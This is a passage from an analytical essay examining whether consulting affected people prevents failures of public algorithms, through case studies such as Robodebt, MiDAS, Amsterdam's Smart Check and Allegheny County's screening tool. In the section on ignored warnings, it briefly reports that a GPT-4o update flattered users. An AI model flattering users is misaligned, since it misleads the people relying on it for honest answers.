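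Something very similar happened to Deanna Amato, whose court case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful. She told the public inquiry, in evidence that Austaxpolicy quotes, that she had worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit only in the second. The system spread her wages over both halves. According to The New Daily (2023), the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry also heard from the mothers of two young men caught up in the scheme who had died by suicide, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

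Robodebt at first looks like a clear example of a failure caused by leaving people out. Most recipients had irregular earnings, and any of them could have explained what was wrong with averaging. In 2014 an official, Tenille Collins, had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing it with "policy, legal or external stakeholders" (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

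But officials already knew about the fault. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the inquiry describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand. That year, a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 another official strongly advised against the proposal. The department that wanted the scheme then removed the references to averaging from its paperwork. The version that reached a cabinet committee in March 2015 stated that the way officials assessed income would not change, and the committee approved it.

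In a mid-2015 pilot, about 60% of the 2,600 people included didn't respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget plans had assumed. This mattered because the department could use averaging against anyone who didn't reply. Recipients could perhaps have explained why so many people would fail to answer, but the pilot revealed the problem without them. A senior official then stopped the written briefing on its results from going to the head of the department.

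Warnings about the scheme continued for years. Colleen Taylor, who worked on it, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. ACOSS, Australia's national council of welfare organisations, took its objections to the minister, who made the process easier to use but kept the averaging. In March 2017 a tribunal ruled that averaging didn't provide enough evidence of a debt, but the department neither appealed nor stopped relying on it. Officials misled the Ombudsman, who reported a month later that the scheme complied with the law. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that it was unlawful, and closed the scheme in June 2020.

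ACOSS's *Submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023) calls co-design the best way to detect problems before they do harm. Robodebt is poor evidence for this, since officials had detected the main problem before they started. In the earlier formula, *q* was close to zero for averaging because asking would have told officials nothing new, and *a* was close to zero because they didn't want to act.

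Consultation might still have helped by exposing the plan earlier. Officials were able to hide averaging from the cabinet partly because few people outside the two departments had seen the plan. If they had had to show it to ACOSS in January 2015, ACOSS could have told ministers and newspapers what it involved before anyone had approved it. Public criticism later failed to stop the scheme for almost three years, but by then ministers had publicly defended it and were counting on the savings.

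The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consult advocacy groups before changing the benefits system and consult frontline staff when designing new programmes. It also recommended that proposals include any legal advice on whether they needed a change in the law, which would have been more directly useful in this case. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. In *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* (2025), ACOSS complained that the government had yet to carry out some of them.

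In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it didn't have enough admissible evidence for a prosecution. In June a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

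### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made much the same mistake. In October 2013 it introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned US$6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned about $460 in every week of the claim. The agency sent questionnaires to people it suspected, often through online accounts they had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as a reason to find them guilty. It could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest.

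*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports a state review of cases up to September 2015. The computer had decided 40,195 fraud cases without human help, and 85% of those decisions were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and even then 44% were wrong, about half the error rate of the fully automated decisions. Together that makes about 44,000 wrongful findings of fraud.

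Claimants seem to have had no part in designing MiDAS. Anyone who had lost a job halfway through a quarter could have explained why the rule was unfair, so asking claimants might well have exposed the fault. But the agency could have found it just as easily by checking a few cases. With an error rate of 85%, a random sample of 20 computer decisions would have contained about 17 mistakes.

The agency also had a financial reason not to look hard for problems. The fund that received the penalties grew from about $3 million in 2011 to more than $150 million in 2016. This makes it less likely that officials would have acted promptly on a warning from claimants, though it doesn't prove they would have ignored one.

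In 2015, Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone. The state's Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that wrongly accused claimants could sue for damages, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October.

### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's difficulties in Thailand are a better example of developers lacking knowledge that other people had. The company had built a system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retina specialists, so a system that could do some of the specialists' work was attractive. In earlier tests on stored images, the system had been about as accurate as specialists.

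In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) followed the system's use in 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, often in rooms they couldn't darken, and some pictures came out dim or blurred. The system rejected images below a certain quality. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, including some that nurses thought were readable. The study's rules then required the patient to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean losing a day's work to travel, so some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. Slow internet connections caused further delays, and when one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients instead of the usual 200.

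The nurses knew about the lighting and the internet, and patients knew what a trip to the hospital would cost them. But the researchers, most of whom worked for Google, had already observed and interviewed nurses before installing the system. The nurses knew the conditions but couldn't have known how these would affect the system, as with the yellow circuit boards in von Hippel and Tyre's factory. Asking more questions would probably have revealed part of the problem, and a week's trial in one clinic would have revealed most of it.

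In response, the developers also changed the rules so that a specialist would look at a rejected image before anyone sent the patient on a journey. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested the system on more than 7,600 patients in nine Thai clinics and found that it caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists. Google licensed the model to health companies in Thailand and India in 2024. The setback occurred during a study that Google had set up to look for such problems, so it's a little unfair to list it alongside Robodebt.

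### Epic's sepsis model and Duke's Sepsis Watch

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is easier to treat if doctors notice it early. Epic, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, offered them a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, and several hundred hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

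Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the threshold the researchers used, the model missed 67% of these cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. It also found few cases that doctors had overlooked. The model flagged only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Nurses could have told Epic that they were getting too many alerts. They would have had much more trouble noticing the cases the model missed, because a patient who never triggers an alert looks the same on the screen whether the model is right or wrong. Patients couldn't have noticed these cases. The researchers found them by comparing the model's scores with patient records. This is ordinary expert testing, but it came after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

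Duke University's hospital took a different approach with Sepsis Watch, which it launched in its emergency department in November 2018. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Elish and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers worked with doctors and nurses from the start. Clinicians helped define sepsis for the model and decide who should see its warnings. Specialist nurses watched a screen, so that alerts didn't interrupt every doctor. When a patient looked at risk, the nurses phoned the doctor in charge, who still made the diagnosis.

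Involving clinicians very likely helped at Duke, since a correct warning doesn't help if the doctor ignores it. But the contrast between the two systems, which writers sometimes use to show that involving clinicians works, is weak evidence because the systems differed in other ways that matter just as much. Duke trained its model on its own patients, while Epic sold one model to hospitals with very different patients and record-keeping habits. Nobody randomly assigned hospitals to the two systems, and the Michigan researchers didn't test Sepsis Watch on their patients.

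Epic's next steps suggest that the technical differences were important. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that the company overhauled its model, changed both the information it used and the outcome it predicted, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Epic could have done all this without holding any workshops. Even at Duke, the people who shaped the system were its users, so its success is little evidence of whether sepsis patients should have been involved too.

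### England's exam grades in 2020

Ofqual, England's exams regulator, consulted the public before it used a statistical model to adjust pupils' grades in 2020. Schools had closed that March because of Covid-19, and the government had cancelled the summer's exams, including the A-levels that universities use to choose students. Ofqual proposed that teachers estimate each pupil's grade and rank the pupils in each subject, and that the model then adjust the grades to keep them in line with those of previous years. The consultation ran for two weeks in April and received more than 12,000 responses.

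The model relied heavily on the results of a school's earlier pupils, adjusted for current pupils' previous exam results. As a simplified example, if nobody at a school had got the top grade in chemistry for three years, the model might give its best chemistry pupil a lower grade, however good she was. Very small classes didn't provide enough data for this, so Ofqual relied more on their teachers' estimates, which were generally higher. Private schools had more small classes and therefore tended to benefit.

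On 13 August, pupils learned that the model had lowered about 39% of their teachers' A-level grades. They protested in the streets, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave way. The exam boards replaced the calculated grades with the teachers' grades wherever those were higher. This inflated grades, and the share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

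The main fault was foreseeable, because a model that uses a school's past results to grade its present pupils is bound to be unfair to some who are much better than their predecessors. A committee of MPs warned in July that the system might disadvantage some groups. Before results day, Huy Duong, a former medical statistician whose son was waiting for his results, used published figures to predict that the model would lower about 39% of grades.

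The consultation had serious limits. Ofqual asked mainly about the aims and principles of the method, before it had settled on a model, and published the full details only on results day. People can agree that grades should be comparable from year to year without realising that a particular girl will lose her university place as a result. Ofqual also tested possible models on earlier years' data, but it had no teacher rankings for those years, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam results. This made the models look more accurate than they could be in 2020.

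A better consultation might have shown people several invented pupils and the grades each method would give them. This could have revealed earlier how strongly people felt, but it wouldn't have removed the choice between inflated grades and unfair ones. Ministers had told Ofqual to avoid inflation, and they changed their minds only when pupils protested and the political damage became too great.

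### Ignored warnings and unforeseen faults

| Case | Who was missing? | Did outsiders know beforehand? | Would asking have exposed the fault? | Would the developer have acted? | Would testing or legal review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Benefit recipients | Recipients knew their earnings varied | Yes, but officials already knew | Almost certainly not | It did, in 2014 |
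| MiDAS | Unemployment claimants | Claimants could have worked it out | Probably | Doubtful | Yes, by rechecking a few cases |
| Thai eye screening | Patients, as far as is known; nurses had some part | Nurses knew the conditions | In part | Yes, and it did | Yes, if done in a clinic |
| Epic's sepsis model | Patients and many of the hospitals that used it | Probably not | Unlikely | Probably, as it later did | Yes, if done in other hospitals |
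| England's grades | Few groups, but the public had no power to decide | Yes | Yes, with a concrete example | Only under pressure | In part |

The answers about what would have happened are judgements, and someone who knows more about a case could reasonably change a cell or two. Even so, only the Thai clinics come close to the standard story, in which users know something the developers don't, and the developers fix the problem once they find out. MiDAS may also fit if its developers didn't realise what spreading wages would do.

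In Australia and England, people in authority had heard about the main risk but went ahead anyway. OpenAI did something similar on a smaller scale when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, despite its testers' doubts. More knowledge doesn't help much in such cases, and giving people outside the organisation the power to delay the launch might have helped more.

The line between an ignored warning and an unforeseen fault isn't always sharp, because people in the same organisation know different things. Junior officials and government lawyers knew what was wrong with Robodebt, but most of the cabinet ministers who approved it didn't know that it involved averaging, so for them the failure was unforeseen. Participation could help in such cases even when it produces no new facts, provided the facts reach someone who could stop the project and would want to.

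### Why a list of failures can't settle the question

Finding that most failed AI systems were built without the people they affect is very little evidence that leaving those people out caused the failures. Suppose that organisations build 1,000 AI systems, 900 without affected people and 100 with them, and that 5% of each group fail badly. Affected people will have been left out of 45 of the 50 failed systems, or 90%, even though leaving them out made no difference to the failure rate.

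Now suppose that participation works, and only 2% of the systems built with affected people fail. The list will then contain 45 failures without participation and 2 with it, so affected people will be missing from 96% of the failures. Participation cuts the failure rate by more than half, but the list looks almost the same as before. To tell the two situations apart, the writer would need to know how many systems of each kind had worked.

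The invented proportions may be close to the real ones. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, only 11% of respondents had involved affected people who weren't users. If that is typical, about nine in ten failed systems would have been built without these people, even if their advice did nothing to prevent failure.

A list of failures leaves out successes such as the Swedish breast-screening trial, which had no reported role for patients in its design. People also write little about routine software that works, such as a program that sorts a city's parking permits correctly. Amsterdam shared details of Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model that it tried and dropped, but few governments do this.

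A list of well-known failures can also make participation look less useful than it is, because it leaves out the failures that participation prevented. If a group of claimants persuades an office to remove a bad rule before a system launches, there is no scandal for journalists to investigate.

Hindsight also makes it easy to imagine a claimant pointing out at a meeting that Robodebt averaged people's earnings. But a real meeting might have focused on the wording of the letters and phone waiting times. Claimants could have raised averaging only if officials had told them about it, and officials were trying to keep it even from the cabinet.

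### A more systematic look at abandoned algorithms

Johnson and colleagues searched more broadly to find out why organisations abandon harmful algorithms. They reviewed every report posted by the end of 2023 in three databases of AI incidents, and added cases from research, web searches and conversations with experts. From these they chose 40 systems that critics had wanted to stop, in areas such as policing, hiring, health care and benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems in at least one place and were still using the other 16.

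This approach is better than picking the most famous disasters, but it doesn't remove selection bias. Every case had attracted calls for abandonment, and the researchers favoured those with plenty of public information. They say the list isn't comprehensive. They didn't compare systems built with and without affected people, so nobody can use the 24 abandoned systems to calculate how much participation reduces failure. The study is more useful for seeing how faults come to light and what happens next.

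Most of the abandoned systems were already in use, so many people suffered harm before anyone withdrew them. Consumer products were abandoned more quickly than systems that organisations used to make decisions about other people, who often didn't know the system existed. Pittsburgh experimented with predicting crime for more than a year before the public found out, and students later obtained records showing that the city hadn't meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods involved.

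Some of the complaints had nothing to do with errors. Critics of police face recognition often object to the surveillance itself, which a more accurate system would only make more effective. Such a system could work as its makers intended and still be unwanted by the people under surveillance. These cases don't support the claim about unanticipated failures, but they do suggest that organisations should involve affected people when deciding whether to build something at all.

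Getting rid of a system after launch can be slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for disabled people whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement. Few organisations corrected the decisions an abandoned system had already made, though England's exam boards did. The time and money that late corrections take make a stronger case for early participation than the failures alone, as long as early participation catches some of the faults.

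Arkansas and Missouri offer a rough comparison. Arkansas introduced an algorithm that sharply cut some disabled people's home-care hours, and nobody in the state government could explain to one of them why it had reduced her care. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court ruled against it. Missouri published its plans for a home-care algorithm before using it. Legal-aid organisations and outside researchers worked with home-care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the algorithm would affect them. Missouri dropped the algorithm before it could do any harm.

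The two states differed in many ways, and one pair of cases can't show that publishing the plan caused the different outcomes. But Missouri passes most of the tests that Robodebt fails, because people outside the government had the knowledge and found the problem in time, and officials acted. The state could have done the same check itself, but the legal-aid groups and nurses did it.

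## What happened when Amsterdam and Allegheny County consulted the people affected

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, before trying it on real applicants. The city also tested the model more thoroughly than most governments do and gave journalists several versions of it. That makes it possible to compare what the recipients expected with what happened. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began using a model to screen reports of child abuse and neglect, but there is much less evidence about what families there said and who heard it.

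### What Smart Check was for

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read welfare applications and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payments may be late during an investigation. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint project by three news organisations, reports that more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

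Amsterdam started designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over caseworkers' initial screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it did investigate, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. It also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since catching mistakes early would avoid having to reclaim money later.

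The model scored each application using 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. It also chose a type of model that shows how each characteristic affects the score.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such a sample is likely to greatly overestimate how many applications need investigating. The city also admitted that the label was partly a matter of opinion.

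### What the Participation Council asked for

The Participation Council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised Amsterdam on work and income policy. In autumn 2021 the Smart Check team explained the model, its data and the tests for bias to the council and answered members' questions. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project.

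openresearch.amsterdam, where the city describes the project, lists three objections. The council thought it was discriminatory to treat year of birth, among other variables, as a sign of fraud. It thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. It also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. On that figure, the city would have to score 1,600 people to find about 48 frauds.

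The city dropped age and some other variables, then carried on. The council had therefore influenced the model itself, which few participants could do in the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed. But the city could still ignore its advice to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported the idea. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. Amsterdam's elected city council heard about the pilot only in March 2023, after officials had worked on the model for years.

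### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

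Whether the model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants depended on what the city counted. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version.

| What to compare | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
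| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. In the last row, Dutch applicants fare worse, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. A model generally can't make all four comparisons equal if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose to equalise the second comparison, so that needless investigations would fall evenly on each group. That choice was defensible, but it was about who should bear the harm, and applicants could have had a useful opinion on it without knowing statistics.

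To fix the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western nationality and a faulty application, and the two groups' shares of wrongful flags became almost equal.

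As a side effect, the repair widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the last row of the table. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be flagged when they had done nothing wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women.

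The city was more confident. Its internal tests suggested that the repaired model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot produced any results, the city told residents in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model judged applications better than staff did and treated most groups more equally.

### Two accounts of the pilot

In spring and summer 2023, Amsterdam used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse Reports found that the number of investigations mostly went up, and that flagged applications were hardly more likely than before to have a real problem. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The journalists also found that applicants with children were more likely to be wrongly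 flagged, a bias the city hadn't checked for.

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable. In the final evaluation it describes, the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer wrongful flags, but the evaluation was inconclusive on whether the model discriminated.

These accounts are hard to reconcile on wrongful flags. If the city investigated more people and found problems at about the same rate, the number of wrongful flags must have risen. The city reports a fall in the number, but it may have meant the proportion, which the project's stated goal was to reduce. For example, caseworkers might flag 100 people and be wrong about 50, while the model flags 130 and is wrong about 64. The proportion of wrongful flags would fall from 50% to 49%, but 14 more people would face a needless investigation.

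The journalists' version deserves more weight because they published their method and data, while the city's project page gives no figures for its claim. The journalists' evidence also has weaknesses. Privacy law stopped the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals, and the officials couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. Any comparison between the model and caseworkers is also rough. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. But Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a better comparison.

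The journalists' and the city's accounts of bias may be closer than they look. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but a gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. With numbers like these, the journalists could be right to report a gap and the city could still be right that it didn't know whether the model discriminated. If wrongful flags were much more common, chance would be a less convincing explanation for a 22% gap.

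The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold for flagging someone was too low, as one might expect given how many bad applications were in the training data. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. Few systems could meet that standard. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the Dutch researcher Hilde Weerts says it is almost impossible to completely prevent discrimination in algorithms. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

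### What the council predicted and what it missed

Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, says the council opposed the pilot partly because the computer system might discriminate. The council also told the city that the model wouldn't add much value. If the journalists are right about the pilot, the council was right on both points.

But the city's team already knew to look for bias, even without the council. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of cheating the childcare benefits system. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university AI lab that the city consulted, also warns that past investigations can pass on old biases. So *q* in the earlier formula was low for bias in general.

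The council's more specific suggestion was to remove age from the model. That may have prevented some unfairness, but the biases that caused problems concerned nationality and gender, which the model never used directly. The most surprising fault came after a fix meant to protect migrants, when the pilot showed bias against Dutch citizens. Welfare recipients were no better placed than data scientists to foresee this, and only a trial on real applications revealed it.

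The council's objections to intrusion and the lack of democratic control didn't depend on how well the model worked. Someone can reasonably think that a city shouldn't score 1,600 people to find 48 frauds, even if it scores them all fairly. Neither the pilot nor a better model could show whether the council was right about that.

If Amsterdam had stopped developing Smart Check in March 2022, it would have saved some of the money and spared applicants a pilot that seems to have led to more investigations. It might also have missed a useful finding from the team's check of caseworkers for bias, which showed that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often than men and non-Dutch applicants.

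### Whether ending the model helped

Ending Smart Check returned applicants to those caseworkers, who were biased in the same direction as the model had been in the pilot. So the decision probably did little for fairness between groups. It may still have helped applicants as a whole, because by the journalists' figures they would face fewer investigations and the city would detect problems about as well.

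A corrected model might have done better than either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, found the decision difficult because it left the caseworkers' bias in place. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why AI has to meet a higher standard than people do. That is a fair question for the city, but less so for the Participation Council, which Van der Vliet says had always maintained that the existing process discriminated too.

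By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a report it had promised on bias among its staff, though it did have a sensible plan for measuring that bias. A draft letter to the city council from mid-2024, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, proposes checking randomly chosen people as well as those who arouse suspicion. The random checks would show whether the groups that staff suspect most really make more mistakes.

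Complaints are a poor substitute. According to the letter, people made 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated them, but only four complaints since 2020 had the word "discrimination" in the recorded description. A woman who is investigated needlessly knows that the investigation was needless, but she can't see whether this happens less often to men.

The letter also says that the city will distinguish more clearly between deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, although Dutch law treats every failure to report required information as fraud. Van der Vliet and other advocates had wanted the city to concentrate on problems such as its distrust of recipients, the constant paperwork, and benefits that hadn't kept up with prices. Even if Smart Check had worked, it would have left all three largely unchanged.

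### What families said about child-welfare models

When someone calls Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses government records to score the risk to the child. Staff see the score when they decide whether to investigate. Critics worry that such tools treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting, because a family that relies on public services leaves more government records than one that pays for private help. *The Devil is in the Details*, which examines the values built into the tool, cites the wider argument that child-welfare agencies often respond to poverty with punishment instead of support.

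For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops on these models with 83 people, including families with experience of the child-welfare system, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they already distrusted the agencies that would use them. Brown and colleagues recommend more openness and better communication, which would help if families have misunderstood a tool, but not much if they understand it and have good reason to distrust the agency.

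Families welcomed some of what was proposed. Slides by Chouldechova (2020), in *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, show that participants liked offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they were wholly opposed to mentioning a statistical tool when making the offer, and felt that telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child would come across as a threat. An agency could easily offer the visits without the statistic, but it would then have to decide whether it was honest to use a model without disclosing it. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) also reports that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some of the proposed uses.

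Brown and colleagues worked with an agency that was developing a model, and asked about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, worked independently of any agency and asked whether such models should be used at all. Most of their 35 participants, who were mainly parents and child-welfare workers, opposed the current models. Participants suggested using the technology differently, for example to evaluate agencies and their staff instead of families, or to help teachers and others who are legally required to report suspected abuse recognize when a report isn't needed. They also wanted data to be used to help get support to families before anyone mistreated a child.

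The different questions probably explain some of the difference in answers, and the choice of participants may explain some too. Stapleton and colleagues recruited 13 people through an organisation for parents who had been through the system, and most lived in New York or California. Few had been in foster care or adopted, and some people with that experience might worry more about agencies that fail to step in. The study is good evidence that people will question a model's purpose if researchers let them, but we can't use it to estimate what share of families in Allegheny County opposes the tool.

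### Whether Allegheny County ignored those families

Pandey and Saxena examined eight official documents about the Allegheny tool and found no sign that the families it scores had taken part. The county's list of frequently asked questions mentions six community meetings about the project. An evaluation names the outside stakeholders as staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. According to Pandey and Saxena, Brown and colleagues recorded families' objection to treating poverty as a risk, but none of the eight documents addresses it.

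The dates weaken that last point.

| Year | Official documents | The tool and the research with families |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Request for proposals | |
| 2016 | | The tool goes live in August |
| 2017 | Development report, ethical analysis, FAQ | |
| 2018 | Process evaluation | US workshops take place |
| 2019 | Updated FAQ, impact evaluation | Brown and colleagues present their results in May |
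| 2024 | County's response to evaluations of its models | |

Five of the eight documents date from 2018 or earlier, before the results came out in 2019. The two from 2019 may also have been written too early to take the results into account. Only the 2024 document was clearly written late enough to do so. It's also unclear whether any of the families were from Allegheny County, because CSDA's *Community Perspectives on the Use of Algorithms by Government*, the project's own summary, says only that the workshops took place in New Zealand and the United States.

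It would therefore be unfair to say that the county repeatedly ignored this research. The more serious criticism is that it launched a tool for scoring families with no record of having asked any of them about it. Toi Āria's *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* dates the US workshops to 2018, two years after the launch. The tool's developers did eventually hear families' views, since Rhema Vaithianathan, first author of the 2017 development report, also worked on the 2019 study.

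As further precautions, the county commissioned an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. According to the ethical analysis, it was hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate predictive tool. But a parent might accept that a score is accurate and still object to an investigation that treats her as a danger when what she needs is money for rent. Pandey and Saxena say the analysis didn't address whether signs of poverty should count towards the score at all.

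The workers who used the tool seem to have made more difference than the families it assessed. Pandey and Saxena cite research by Cheng and others which found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation. Workers reduced it to 9%, though most of them weren't trying to, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They looked at each family's whole situation, and one of them dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant. In Amsterdam the caseworkers were biased too, so letting staff overrule a model won't always make decisions fairer.

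*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) describes a later survey of the wider public. In April 2021, researchers asked nearly 1,500 residents about public algorithms and weighted the answers to match the county's population. This is a reasonable way to learn what taxpayers think, but families under investigation can easily be outnumbered by other respondents.

### Advice and the power to stop

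Neither Amsterdam's recipients nor Allegheny's families could block a model. Pandey and Saxena contrast Allegheny with Oakland, California, where the city council must consider a privacy commission's advice and conclude that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs before it approves surveillance technology. Residents still have no veto, but officials can't wait until a system is about to start before telling elected politicians about it, as they did in Amsterdam. Oakland's commission has struggled, too. It has nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had asked for.

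People with no formal role can also stop a system. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of getting into trouble with the law.

Pandey and Saxena say that one good counterexample would refute their argument. It would have to be a co-design project that made a public AI system accountable to the community without any outside legal authority. Smart Check comes fairly close. The Participation Council had no legal power to stop the model, yet it got variables removed, and the city later abandoned the project for one of the reasons the council had given. But the city had already overruled the council once, and it abandoned the project 20 months after that, when its own pilot had gone badly and the alderman would have had to defend the results in public. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have kept using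 Smart Check against the council's advice.

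## What studies of software and health research show about involving users

Amsterdam and Allegheny County are only two cases, and nobody can rerun their projects with more or less consultation to compare the resulting models. Ordinary software offers far more cases. For decades, researchers have studied whether systems such as accounting and forecasting programs do better when their users help develop them. They typically measure how much users took part and how well the system turned out, then calculate the correlation between the two. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

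### What the reviews found

Early reviews found only weak evidence that involving users helps. In *User Involvement and MIS Success*, Ives and Olson (1984) found that much of the research on management information systems (MIS) was badly designed and concluded that nobody had convincingly demonstrated the benefits of involving users. Only 36% of the studies they reviewed found a positive effect, according to Bano and Zowghi (2014) in *A Systematic Review on the Relationship between User Involvement and System Success*. The figure was 37% in Cavaye's 1995 review.

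Later reviews were more favourable. Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success*, combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that users' participation correlated moderately with a system's quality, its use, users' satisfaction and the benefit to the organisation, but very weakly with the system's impact on individuals. He and King (2008), in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development*, called participation "minimally-to-moderately beneficial". They found that it improved people's attitudes and behaviour more than their productivity, and suspected that the effect on attitudes was largely due to how heavily academics and consultants had promoted participation.

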